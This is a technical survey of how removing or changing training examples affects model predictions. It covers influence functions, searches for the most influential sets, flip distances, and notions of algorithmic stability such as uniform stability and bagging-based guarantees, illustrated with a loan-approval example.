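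The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, that training has reached a minimum, and that H has an inverse. It also assumes that the effect of changing an example's weight is linear from 1 to 0. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first three conditions, which is why Yang and colleagues restricted their study to it. Neural networks are harder because their loss has many minima and training often stops before reaching any of them.

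The idea comes from robust statistics. In 1974 Frank Hampel published a paper on the "influence curve", which describes how a statistic responds when a vanishingly small amount of data appears at some point d. If T(F) is the value of the statistic on a distribution F, and δ_d is a distribution with all its mass at d, the influence function is the limit of

[T((1 − ε)F + εδ_d) − T(F)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace precursors back to the 1940s, and list the "infinitesimal jackknife" of 1972 and Cook's regression diagnostics of 1977 among the related methods. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the influence function to modern machine learning in 2017, with ways to estimate it without inverting H explicitly. They asked how each training example affects the loss on one test input.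 Yang and colleagues replaced that loss with the predicted probability, since they wanted to know when the prediction itself would change.

### From one example to a set

The most influential set of size k is the group of k training examples whose removal most changes a chosen quantity. If that quantity is the score for x, the flip distance for deletions is the smallest k at which removing this set moves the score past the threshold.

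Refitting the model without each possible group of training examples is infeasible even on small datasets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that with 400 data points, testing every way to remove four would take more than 33 years at one second per refit.

An alternative is the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). It computes an influence score for every data point, sorts the scores, and adds up the most extreme ones, up to some limit (say 1% of the data). The sum is the predicted change from removing that group. This takes one fit, one quick calculation per data point and a sort.

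Broderick and colleagues then refit the model without the chosen group. This gives the actual change from removing that group, so the largest possible change must be at least that big.

Their best-known case is a trial of microcredit (small loans) in Mexico with 16,561 households. The original regression put the effect of access to credit on business profit at −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for local prices, with a standard error of 5.88. Broderick and colleagues predicted from one household's influence score that dropping it would raise the estimate by 4.95. They dropped it, reran the regression and got +0.40. The change of sign alone isn't very alarming, because the original estimate was indistinguishable from zero. But dropping 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

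Estimates with much stronger statistical significance can be sensitive too. In a study of about 22,000 people in Oregon, some of whom had won access to public health insurance in a lottery, most of the measured health benefits had p-values well below 0.01. Removing around 0.5% of the sample reversed the sign of most of them. By contrast, reversing one estimated effect of a Mexican cash-transfer programme on poor households required removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample. Broderick and colleagues attribute these differences in sensitivity mainly to how large an estimate is compared with the noise in the data, and they show that a larger sample of the same kind doesn't remove the sensitivity.

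These are estimates of average effects, but the method works for any smooth function of the parameters, including one applicant's score. Yang and colleagues independently developed a very similar procedure for predictions.

The refits usually confirmed the predicted changes, with one large exception. In a model that combined seven microcredit trials, one parameter measured how much the effect varied between countries. The scores predicted that dropping 177 households would lower the parameter's logarithm from −2.31 to −4.07, but the refit raised it to −0.15. Broderick and colleagues attribute the error to the fact that a measure of spread can't fall below zero, a limit that a straight-line approximation ignores.

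### When separate scores miss a group

Adding up scores can also fail because the effect of removing an example depends on which others have been removed. In the tree's second leaf, with 90 "approve" labels and 10 "refuse" labels, deleting 81 "approve" labels flips the prediction. The influence function puts the effect of each deletion at 0.1 percentage points. By that estimate, deleting all 90 would lower the "approve" share only from 90% to 81%, and no set of deletions would flip the prediction. The estimate is wrong because it is linear and doesn't account for each deletion making the remaining labels count for more.

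Broderick and colleagues warn about such cases. If no group appears able to produce a change based on the scores, they advise concluding only that no *small* group can, since a small one would have shown up in the approximation. That is reasonable for the leaf, where the true answer is 81 labels out of 100, but it turned out to be too optimistic as a general rule.

Huang and colleagues tested AMIP on linear regressions where removing 1% of the data or less was known to reverse the slope. Their simplest example has 1,000 points scattered around a line with slope −1, and a single outlier at one million on both axes. The outlier pulls the fitted slope to almost +1. Yet its influence score is tiny, because the score is proportional to the point's distance from the fitted line, which passes almost exactly through the outlier. AMIP therefore picked an ordinary point to remove, and the slope stayed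 positive.

Exact leave-one-out retraining catches a lone outlier, but not a clump of them. In another test, ten points sat far from the other 1,000, and the slope was 0.52 with them and −0.99 without them. Removing any one of the ten makes little difference because the other nine keep the fitted line almost unchanged, which statisticians call masking. Both AMIP and the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects predicted that no ten deletions would reverse the slope, and removing the ten points each method picked did not reverse it. Huang and colleagues also proved that when two neighbouring points move far enough from the rest, the sum of their separate effects shrinks to zero, whatever the effect of removing both.

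The same thing happened with real data. In a dataset of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mice, removing 172 (0.26%) reversed the association between two genes. The two additive methods failed to find a reversal even when allowed to remove 656 measurements. They also failed on a sample of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, where three houses determined whether a larger swimming pool was associated with a higher or a lower price.

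Greedy removal did much better. It removes the single most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every effect and repeats. Once it has removed a few examples from a clump, the rest no longer mask each other's influence. When it used exact leave-one-out effects at each step, it was the only method that found a reversal in every test. It took 76 seconds on 75,000 simulated points with 50 variables, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. The methods based on mathematical programming took from four minutes to over an hour, and each missed at least one reversal.

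Greedy removal can also fail because it can't undo an early choice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates this with a line fitted to five points, where the task is to remove the three points that together change the slope the most. The greedy method removes point A first because A has the largest effect by itself. But the best three points to remove are the leftmost ones, which don't include A. Removing those three makes the line flat, and the greedy method can't do this because it has already used one of its three deletions on A.

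Huang and colleagues knew of contrived failures like this and looked for realistic ones without success. Konrad and Kuschnig found one in the microcredit trial from Mongolia. For deletions that lower the estimated effect, the greedy method made a poor choice, and its later deletions never matched the effect of removing the best set. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues accepted any small group that reversed the conclusion, while Konrad and Kuschnig wanted the best group of each size. In most of their datasets, greedy removal came close to the largest possible effect, often with a different set of examples.

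### An exact search for some linear models

Konrad and Kuschnig found the best sets with an algorithm that is both exact and fast. It applies to a model with one slope β, fitted by least squares. Let r_i be the residual of example i, which is its vertical distance from the fitted line. Removing a set of examples lowers the slope by exactly

(sum of x_i r_i over the removed examples) / (sum of x_i² over the remaining examples).

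The numerator measures the removed examples' upward pull on the slope, and the denominator measures how strongly the remaining data constrain the slope. Removing a set of examples can have a large effect through either one, but scores computed separately for each example miss the effect through the denominator.

Write w_i for x_i r_i and c_i for x_i². The best set maximises a ratio, which looks as if it would require trying every combination. An old trick, published by Werner Dinkelbach in 1967, avoids this by asking whether any set achieves a ratio above some guess η. That is the same as asking whether the numerator minus η times the denominator can be positive. Rearranged, this difference is the sum of w_i + ηc_i over the removed examples, minus a constant. Each example now has its own score again, so the best set for a given η is simply the k examples with the highest scores. The algorithm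 runs as follows:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Score every example as w_i + ηc_i and take the k highest.
3. Calculate the true effect of removing those k, and make that the new η.
4. Repeat until the set stops changing.

For example, suppose a model fits the slope β of a line through the origin to five points, and approves an applicant whose score, βx, is at least zero. The fitted slope is 0.9, so an applicant with x = 1 scores 0.9 and is approved. Can deleting two of the five points reverse that decision?

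| Point | x | y | w | c | Score, η = 0 | Score, η = 0.83 | Score, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3.9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.33 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.33 | 5 |
| U | 1 | −2.1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.17 | −2 |
| V | 1 | −2.1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.17 | −2 |

The first round picks P and Q, which are also the pair with the highest influence scores. Removing them lowers the slope by 5/6, or 0.83, which leaves the applicant's score just above zero. With η = 0.83, Q and R have the highest scores. Removing them instead lowers the slope by 3/3 = 1, and the applicant's score drops to −0.1. The third round picks Q and R again, so the search stops. No single deletion lowers the slope by more than 0.3, so the flip distance is two.

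The approximate methods all get this wrong. Greedy removal starts with P, which has the largest effect on its own, but then still has to remove both Q and R, so it gives an answer of three deletions. Influence scores do worse, because the three positive scores add up to a predicted fall of only 0.55, which suggests that no set of deletions could flip the answer.

Konrad and Kuschnig proved that the procedure always ends with the best set, provided that every possible removal leaves some variation in x. It matched an exhaustive search on all of the more than 10,000 simulated datasets per design. With a million examples and 100,000 deletions, it took less than a fifth of a second and at most six rounds. On the seven microcredit trials, it reversed the sign of every estimate with 15 deletions or fewer. Using AMIP scores had taken 16 deletions for the estimate that was hardest to reverse, so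 the approximation did well there.

For the models it covers, the algorithm can also prove that a prediction withstands deletions, which the other methods cannot do. If deleting the best set of each size up to k fails to flip the prediction, then no set of up to k deletions can flip it, so the failed search is a pointwise certificate.

But the method covers few models, because the quantity of interest must be a single slope or something proportional to it, such as a prediction βx. If there are other variables, the analyst first subtracts the parts of x and y that they explain. The result is exact only if those adjustments stay fixed when examples are removed. Logistic regression and neural networks don't have the required ratio form.

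One of Konrad and Kuschnig's applications concerns single predictions. They fitted a line to 5,749 pairs of sentences to predict people's similarity ratings from a language model's similarity score. For two headlines about Mitt Romney's choice of running mate, the prediction was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to delete 2,545 of the pairs to push it above 1, and 4,211 to do the same for two sentences about a cancer drug. Konrad and Kuschnig describe this as substantial sensitivity, but the smaller number is 44% of the data, so one could equally call these predictions hard to change.

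### How many examples decide a classifier's answer

Yang and colleagues tried to estimate flip distances for ordinary text classifiers. The first algorithm adds up influence scores, starting with the largest, until the predicted probability crosses the threshold. The second algorithm approximately updates the model to remove the effect of the resulting set, recalculates the influence of each example in the set, and looks for a smaller set within it. On film reviews, with features from the language model BERT, this reduced the average set from 484 examples to 303.

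They then removed each set and retrained. The table gives the results of the second algorithm with BERT features. Both percentages are shares of all test inputs, and the averages cover only the inputs for which the algorithm proposed a set.

| Task | Training examples | Average size of set | Set proposed | Prediction flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
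| Essay grades | 11,678 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 18,000 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

About a quarter of the sets proposed for tweets failed to flip the prediction. The search for smaller sets partly explains this, since the first algorithm's larger sets flipped 73% of the predictions, compared with 68% for the smaller ones. If a set's estimated effect only just crosses the threshold, its actual effect can easily fall short.

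For about nine in ten of the essay predictions, the algorithm went through the whole training set without finding enough influence to change the answer. Some deletions would still change those predictions. Only 10% of the essays had the top grade, and a model trained on those alone would presumably give every essay the top grade. As in the leaf with 90 "approve" labels, the straight-line approximation probably stopped being accurate long before the real limit.

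Even a set of training examples that does flip the prediction may not settle a dispute. Yang and colleagues point out that several different sets may each flip the same prediction, and that the examples in a set need not be wrong or irrelevant. Someone still has to judge whether those examples belong in the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the effects from experiments instead of derivatives. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a different random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded the margin for every test image, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from which training images were present. It has one weight per training image, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. On new random subsets, the predicted margins had a correlation above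 0.99 with the true ones.

The weights also show which images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the networks give a wrong answer by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data), or by mislabelling just 35. Levine and Feizi's voting method certified half of the test images against 392 relabellings. The figures of 35 and 392 describe different classifiers, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same flip distance, but they suggest that voting gives real protection.

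Those experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has mostly tried to make the estimates more accurate or reduce the computation they need. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks across all their subset sizes and two datasets, which few other groups have the computing power to do. TRAK, a 2023 method from some of the same researchers, needs far fewer networks because it treats the network as a related logistic regression. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* extended Yang and colleagues' approach from deleting training examples to changing their labels.

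### How accurate the shortcuts are

The main alternative to the influence function is the Newton step. It uses nearly the same formula, but computes the Hessian on the data that remain after the deletion instead of on the full data. This accounts for the greater weight of each remaining example. If the loss is quadratic, as in least squares, the Newton step is exact. For the leaf with 90 "approve" labels, it gives the correct answer of 81 deletions. It requires a new matrix inverse for every set of deleted examples, so few people use it at scale.

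Experiments in 2019 had already shown that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group, and that Newton steps come closer. The theory of the time couldn't explain this. It assumed that the loss curves sharply everywhere, and in logistic regression the curvature fades away as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins replaced this with a condition on the loss near the Newton step itself. They then worked out how the errors grow in a simple test case, logistic regression on normally distributed features. With n training examples, d features and k deletions (and k and d well below √n), the typical distances between the estimated parameters are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

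| Distance between | Random set of k | Worst set of k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retrained model | kd / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |
| Influence function and Newton step | (k + d)√(kd) / n² | (k² + d√(kd)) / n² |

When the number of features d is much larger than the number of deletions k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), which is ten for 800 features and eight deletions. For the worst set of deletions, the advantage disappears from the formulas once k is well above d, because both distances grow like k²/n².

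A compromise called the rescaled influence function adds up the Newton steps for single deletions, so each example keeps its own score. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that in their test case it is almost as accurate as the full Newton step for the worst sets. For large random sets, it needs a further correction, which multiplies the total by n/(n − k). When they removed random film reviews from the training data of a classifier with BERT features, the corrected version and the Newton step came much closer to the results of retraining than the plain influence function did.

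In least-squares regression, the rescaled influence function equals the sum of exact leave-one-out effects, which Huang and colleagues found had missed the ten-point clump, the mouse genes and the swimming pools. Normally distributed features hardly ever contain a distant clump of points, so the favourable theory doesn't cover the data on which the method failed. Huang and colleagues recommend plotting the data as well, since a simple plot would have revealed the points that the scores missed.

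For neural networks, Rubinstein and Hopkins say that significant questions remain about the accuracy of both methods.

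## Algorithmic stability and what it promises about a learning method

Influence scores and deletion sets describe one prediction from one dataset. Learning theorists studied the effect of single examples for a different reason, to explain why a model fitted to a sample also works on cases outside it. A bank can check how well its model fits the applicants in its records, but it cares about next year's, and a model can fit old records perfectly by memorising them.

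The generalisation gap is the average loss on new cases minus the average loss on the training examples. One explanation for a small gap is that the class of models has limited flexibility. If no model in the class could have fitted arbitrary labels, a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

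This explanation does not help with k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the k training examples most similar to x, because its VC dimension is infinite. But a changed training example affects only the predictions near it, and in 1978 Rogers and Wagner used that fact to bound the method's error. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, this approach depends on how an algorithm searches the space of possible models, whereas the VC approach depends only on the size of the space. Stability in this sense is a property of a learning method and was never meant to describe the answer given to one applicant.

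### Which parts are maxima and which are averages

Write z = (x, y) for an example, ℓ(A_S, z) for the loss at z of the model trained on S, and S∖i for the dataset without example i. Most of the definitions start from the same quantity,

D_i(S, z) = |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)|,

which is how much the loss at z changes when example i goes missing. They differ in what they do with it.

- Uniform stability γ requires D_i(S, z) ≤ γ for every dataset, every deleted example and every test point.
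- Hypothesis stability averages D_i(S, z) over random datasets and random new test points.
- Pointwise hypothesis stability averages D_i(S, z_i) over random datasets, so the test point is the deleted example itself.
- Error stability compares the average loss over all test points before and after the deletion, for every dataset and every deleted example. Losses that rise at some points and fall at others can cancel out.
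- On-average stability replaces example i with a fresh example z′ and averages how much higher the loss at z′ is when z′ is outside the training set than when it is inside. This version keeps the sign of the difference.

(For uniform stability, some papers replace an example where others delete one. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that a bound of γ for deletion implies a bound of 2γ for replacement.)

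Bousquet and Elisseeff call one form of stability "pointwise hypothesis stability" because they measure the loss at one of the training points, but they still average over samples, so it isn't a guarantee for one applicant. It does detect memorisation. For example, a method might store its records, return the stored label for anyone it has seen, and return "refuse" for everyone else. Deleting a record doesn't change the answer for new applicants, so hypothesis stability is close to zero. But it changes the answer for the deleted applicant if the stored label was "approve", so pointwise hypothesis stability is large.

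A more recent family of definitions, (ε, δ)-stability, concerns the prediction instead of the loss and allows a few exceptions. ε is the largest change that counts as small, and δ limits how often a larger one may occur. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, draw the dataset and the test point at random from a population, and require that deleting one example changes the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, give a stronger definition, in which at most a fraction δ of the training examples can change the prediction by more than ε when deleted, whatever the dataset and test point. They also define a worst-case version, in which deleting any single example changes the prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ, where the probability comes only from the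 algorithm's own randomness.

| Notion | Dataset | Changed example | Test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Hypothesis | Average | Average, in effect, since the sample is random | Average |
| Pointwise hypothesis | Average | Average, in effect | The deleted example |
| Error | Maximum | Maximum | Average |
| On-average | Average | Average | The fresh example, hence an average |
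| (ε, δ), Kim and Barber | Random | Random | Random |
| (ε, δ), Soloff and colleagues | Maximum | Average | Maximum |
| Worst-case (ε, δ) | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |

### The expected gap is average stability

On-average stability exactly equals the expected generalisation gap. The proof requires only that the examples are drawn independently from one population and that the training algorithm ignores their order.

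1. Let z′ be a fresh draw that is not in S. The expected loss on new cases is E ℓ(A_S, z′).
2. The expected training loss is E ℓ(A_S, z_i), which is the same for every i.
3. z_i and z′ come from the same population, so exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was. The exchange turns S into Sⁱ, the dataset with z′ in place of z_i. Therefore E ℓ(A_S, z_i) = E ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z′).
4. Subtracting gives

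E[gap] = E[ℓ(A_S, z′) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, z′)].

The right-hand side compares the loss at z′ of a model trained without z′ with the loss at z′ of a model trained with it. If the method has uniform stability γ under replacement, this difference is at most γ, so the expected gap is also at most γ, regardless of the number of possible models.

Stability makes the training loss a reliable estimate of the loss on new cases, but it doesn't make either loss low. Suppose a leaf holds 100 labels from a population in which half of the applicants deserve approval, and it predicts the average label. Under squared error, the expected loss is 0.2475 on the training labels and 0.2525 on new ones. The gap is only 0.005, yet the leaf is useless because it gives good and bad applicants the same prediction.

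### Why a penalty makes learning stable

Many methods choose parameters w by minimising the average training loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, z_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Suppose the loss is convex in w, and moving w by a distance d changes the loss at any example by at most Ld. Let w be the minimiser for S, and w′ the minimiser for a dataset S′ that differs from S in one example. We want to bound the distance between w and w′.

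1. The penalty makes F_S curve upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖². Moving from its minimum w to w′ therefore raises it by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². In the same way, moving from w′ to w raises F_S′ by at least that much.
2. Add the two inequalities. The terms for the n − 1 shared examples cancel, and so do the penalties. What remains is

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(w′, z_i) − ℓ(w, z_i) + ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w′, z_i′)].

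3. Each of the two differences in loss is at most L‖w − w′‖, so the right-hand side is at most (2L/n)‖w − w′‖. Dividing gives ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).
4. The loss at any test point therefore changes by at most 2L²/(λn).

This is uniform stability of order 1/(λn). With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and λ = 0.01, replacing one record changes the loss on any applicant by at most 0.02. Raising λ to 1 lowers this limit to 0.0002 but also pulls the parameters towards zero, so the model may fit badly. In the extreme case, the model is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the data at all.

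The derivation doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex. In 2016 Hardt, Recht and Singer showed by a different argument that gradient descent on smooth convex losses is uniformly stable even without a penalty. The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, so shorter training makes the method more stable. They also proved bounds for nonconvex losses, but these are much weaker.

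### From the average dataset to the one in hand

The identity holds on average over all the samples the bank might have drawn. The bank has only one sample, and its gap could be far from the average. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, explain why this matters in practice. People usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest error, and each extra version is another chance to get a misleading figure, so these users need a bound that fails only with some very small probability δ.

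Averaged definitions such as hypothesis stability give much weaker guarantees when δ, the allowed probability that a bound fails, is small. The known bounds grow like 1/√δ under hypothesis stability, but only roughly like √log(1/δ) under uniform stability. When δ is one in a million, those factors are 1,000 and 3.7. This difference is the main reason theorists accept a definition as strict as uniform stability.

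Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the original bound for uniform stability in 2002. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the gap by at most about 2γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity strays from its mean when it depends on many independent inputs, each with little effect. Applied to the gap, it gives a bound of order γ√n + 1/√n. This works well if γ is of order 1/n. But in the penalised problem a good choice of λ is often around 1/√n, which makes γ about 1/√n as well. Then γ√n stays constant however much data the bank collects, so the bound is useless.

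Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced γ√n with √γ, and a year later they reduced the dependence to γ times logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed another logarithmic term. The table gives each bound without its constants. The last two columns set γ = 1/√n, δ = 0.01 and every missing constant to one, so they show only how the bounds scale.

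| Year | Result | Bound on the gap | n = 10,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | (γ√n + 1/√n)√log(1/δ) | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrak | (√γ + 1/√n)√log(1/δ) | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | γ log(n) log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.3 | 0.043 |
| 2019 | Bousquet and colleagues | γ log(n) log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.45 | 0.009 |

The gap cannot exceed 1 for these losses, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The newest bound has the best rate, but with 10,000 examples its logarithmic factors outweigh that improvement, at least with these made-up constants. Bousquet and colleagues advise against discarding the 2018 bound, because it has no log n factors.

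*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that no general bound on the gap can beat the order of γ + 1/√n, which the newest upper bound already matches up to logarithms. The 1/√n term comes from sampling and is present even for a fixed rule that ignores the data, so making γ much smaller than 1/√n does not improve the bound. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) avoids this limit by bounding the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does on new cases than the best model available. Uniform stability can give a high-probability bound on the excess risk as small as order log(n)/n.

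### Both leaves get the same bound

All these bounds concern an average over applicants. The two-leaf tree can again illustrate what uniform stability leaves out for a single applicant. Suppose an applicant's score is the share of "approve" labels in their leaf. Relabelling one example changes the score by 0.01 if the example is in the same leaf, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This holds for any set of labels, so the score has uniform stability 0.01 under relabelling.

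The bound of 0.01 is exact for both leaves, since changing one label moves either score by that amount. But flipping the prediction takes four relabellings in the 53–47 leaf and 41 in the 90–10 leaf, because the margins are 3 and 40 percentage points. The definition does not take the margin into account.

Applying uniform stability directly to the answer is not useful. Suppose a wrong answer has loss 1 and a right one has loss 0. For each leaf, some dataset splits the labels 50–50, and changing one label then switches the answer from "approve" to "refuse" and changes the loss by 1. Uniform stability must hold for every dataset, so γ is 1 for both leaves, the worst possible value. The same is true of almost any classifier whose answers depend on its training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff deal with this by studying classifiers that apply a threshold to a numerical score, and proving stability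 for the score.

### Testing for stability from the outside

When an algorithm is too complicated to analyse mathematically, researchers can test its stability by repeatedly training it with and without some example and checking whether the predictions change. Kim and Barber proved that when data are limited, such tests can hardly ever confirm stability.

They consider black-box tests, which may run the algorithm on any datasets, real or simulated, and look at the predictions, but can't look inside the algorithm. The test must be valid without assumptions, meaning that it calls an unstable algorithm stable with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the population. Let δ* be the true probability that deleting an example changes a prediction by more than ε, and let κ be roughly the number of separate training sets that the available data would fill. If the algorithm really is (ε,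 δ)-stable, the chance that the test confirms this is at most

α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ.

Suppose the bank trains on all the labelled data it has, so that κ = 1, and that α and δ are both 10%. Even for a perfectly stable algorithm (δ* = 0), the test confirms stability at most 11% of the time. Declaring the algorithm stable at random 10% of the time would also be a valid test, and nearly as good. With ten times as much data the limit rises to 29%, and it reaches 100% only with about 22 times as much.

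A simple test reaches this limit when κ is a whole number and small enough for these error rates. It splits the data into κ separate training sets, trains on each one with and without its last example, and counts the large changes. More sophisticated resampling therefore adds nothing, which Kim and Barber call surprising.

The proof alters a stable algorithm so that it returns a corrupted model whenever the training data contain one particular value, such as an income specified to infinitely many decimal places. It then alters the population so that this income turns up just often enough to make the altered algorithm unstable. Because there are uncountably many possible incomes, the proof can choose one that the test has no chance of trying by itself. Unless that income is in the bank's data, the test gets the same results as it did with the original algorithm. The altered algorithm is unstable,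 so the test must rarely classify it as stable, and therefore must rarely classify the original as stable either.

This case is arguably absurd, since real algorithms don't contain such traps, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the algorithm, and the test was meant to work without one. The trap is in the training procedure, so it hardly helps to know that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear ones. The derivation for penalised learning shows how much it helps to know the procedure itself.

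Leave-one-out retraining on the bank's own records gives exact results for that dataset, but it doesn't establish how the algorithm would behave on another sample.

### Bagging makes any bounded method stable on average

Stability is hard to confirm, but bagging can build it in. This version of bagging trains models on random samples of the data ("bags") and averages their scores rather than taking a vote. Soloff and colleagues proved that this gives average-case stability for any underlying algorithm whose scores lie in a bounded range, with no assumptions about the data.

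To simplify the argument, suppose each example enters each bag independently with probability p. Let a be the score for x from a model trained on one random bag, and let ā be the average of a over all possible bags.

1. Removing example i from the dataset leaves exactly the bags that never contained it. A little algebra shows that the average score then changes by Cov(I_i, a)/(1 − p), where I_i is 1 if example i is in the bag and 0 if it isn't.
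2. The score a can't be strongly correlated with many independent things at once. The I_i are independent with variance p(1 − p), so their squared covariances with a add up to at most p(1 − p) times the variance of a.
3. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The squared changes from all n deletions therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)).
4. If more than a fraction δ of the examples each changed the score by more than ε, that total would be more than nδε².

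So the bagged method is (ε, δ)-stable whenever δε² is at least p/(4n(1 − p)). The version that Soloff and colleagues prove for the usual ways of drawing bags is almost the same:

δε² ≥ (1/(4(n − 1))) · p/(1 − p).

With bags of half the data, at most 25 examples can each change a given score by more than 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for 500 training examples as for a million. Bags of 10% of the data lower it to two, and bags of 90% raise it to 225, but smaller bags usually reduce accuracy. The guarantee holds for any dataset and any test point, even ones chosen by an adversary. Soloff and colleagues show that nobody can improve it by more than a constant factor without knowing more about the underlying algorithm.

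The guarantee is still only an average over which example is deleted, and an attacker would target the 25. For the worst single example, bagging guarantees only that the score changes by at most p, the share of bags that contain it. The pointwise certificates for bagging build on the same fact. Soloff and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved either, using a method that returns 1 if x is in its training data and 0 otherwise. If x appears once in the dataset, a share p of the bags contain it, so the average score is p, and deleting x lowers the score to 0.

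In simulations by Soloff and colleagues with 500 examples and 200 features, logistic regression with almost no penalty was far less stable than the bound requires, while its bagged version met the bound easily. With 1,000 examples, logistic regression was about as stable without bagging as with it. Deep regression trees were very unstable until they were bagged.

These experiments averaged 10,000 models, but the bound assumes an average over every possible bag. Averaging a finite number of models adds sampling error. Making that error as small as the guarantee itself requires about as many models as training examples, which is rarely realistic.

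### Other changes to the data, and other ensembles

Deleting a record is only one thing that can happen to a dataset. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, extend the bagging result to any kind of change and any way of averaging over modified data. They describe the change by a distribution P over pairs (Z, Z′), where Z is the original data and Z′ the changed version. They describe the ensemble by a rule Q that turns a dataset into a random modified one. The ensembled algorithm A_Q averages the output of A over the datasets that Q produces, and its instability is the mean squared change

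β² = E[(A_Q(Z) − A_Q(Z′))²].

If A returns values between 0 and 1, β² is at most a quarter of the largest mean squared change that the same averaging would leave in any function with values between −1 and 1. This maximum depends only on P and Q, so when it is small, the ensemble's randomness keeps its output stable for every such A. For deletion and bagging, the general theorem gives the same bound as Soloff and colleagues.

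Barber and Samworth point out that the mean squared change from deleting one example is an average notion of stability, even if an adversary chooses the dataset, because the deleted example is still random. A bound on this change that holds for every dataset is therefore not a worst-case guarantee.

In the two-leaf tree, deleting a random one of the 200 examples changes the first leaf's approval share by 0.36 percentage points (root mean square) and the second leaf's by 0.21. Unlike uniform stability, this measure separates the leaves, but only by a factor of 1.7, while their flip distances for deletion are 7 and 81. It also counts changes that make a prediction more secure as well as those that make it less secure. The largest change from any single deletion is in the second, more secure leaf, where deleting one of the ten "refuse" examples raises the approval share by 0.91 points and makes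 the prediction more secure.

Their other examples use different ensembles. Suppose that s of the n numbers in a dataset are corrupted at random positions, and all values lie between −B and B. Averaging the algorithm over copies of the data with added normal noise of standard deviation σ keeps the mean squared change below

s(e^(4B²s/σ²) − 1)/(4n).

With n = 1,000, B = 1 and σ = 2, that is 0.0004 for one corrupted number and 55 for ten. A value of 55 is meaningless for an output between 0 and 1. Masking several corruptions at once takes much more noise, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 is already large for data between −1 and 1.

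For missing data, the ensemble hides more of the dataset. If it hides about λ times as much as is typically missing, the mean squared change is of order 1/λ, provided that what goes missing doesn't depend too strongly on the data.

A privacy guarantee would also imply stability, since it hides each person's record, but Barber and Samworth find that the stability bound derived this way is much weaker than their own. When each bag holds half the data, the privacy-based bound is 0.25 for any number of examples, while theirs is about 0.0005 for 500 examples. They leave open how much accuracy an ensemble loses by being made stable. The loss can be complete, since a method that always gives the same output is perfectly stable but ignores the data.

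### A bound for each pair of examples

The notion that comes closest to a measure for one applicant is locally elastic stability. Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, replace the single number γ with a function of two examples, requiring

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S∖i, z)| ≤ β(z_i, z)

for every dataset S. The bound may be large for one pair of deleted example and test point and tiny for another. Uniform stability is the largest value of β over all pairs.

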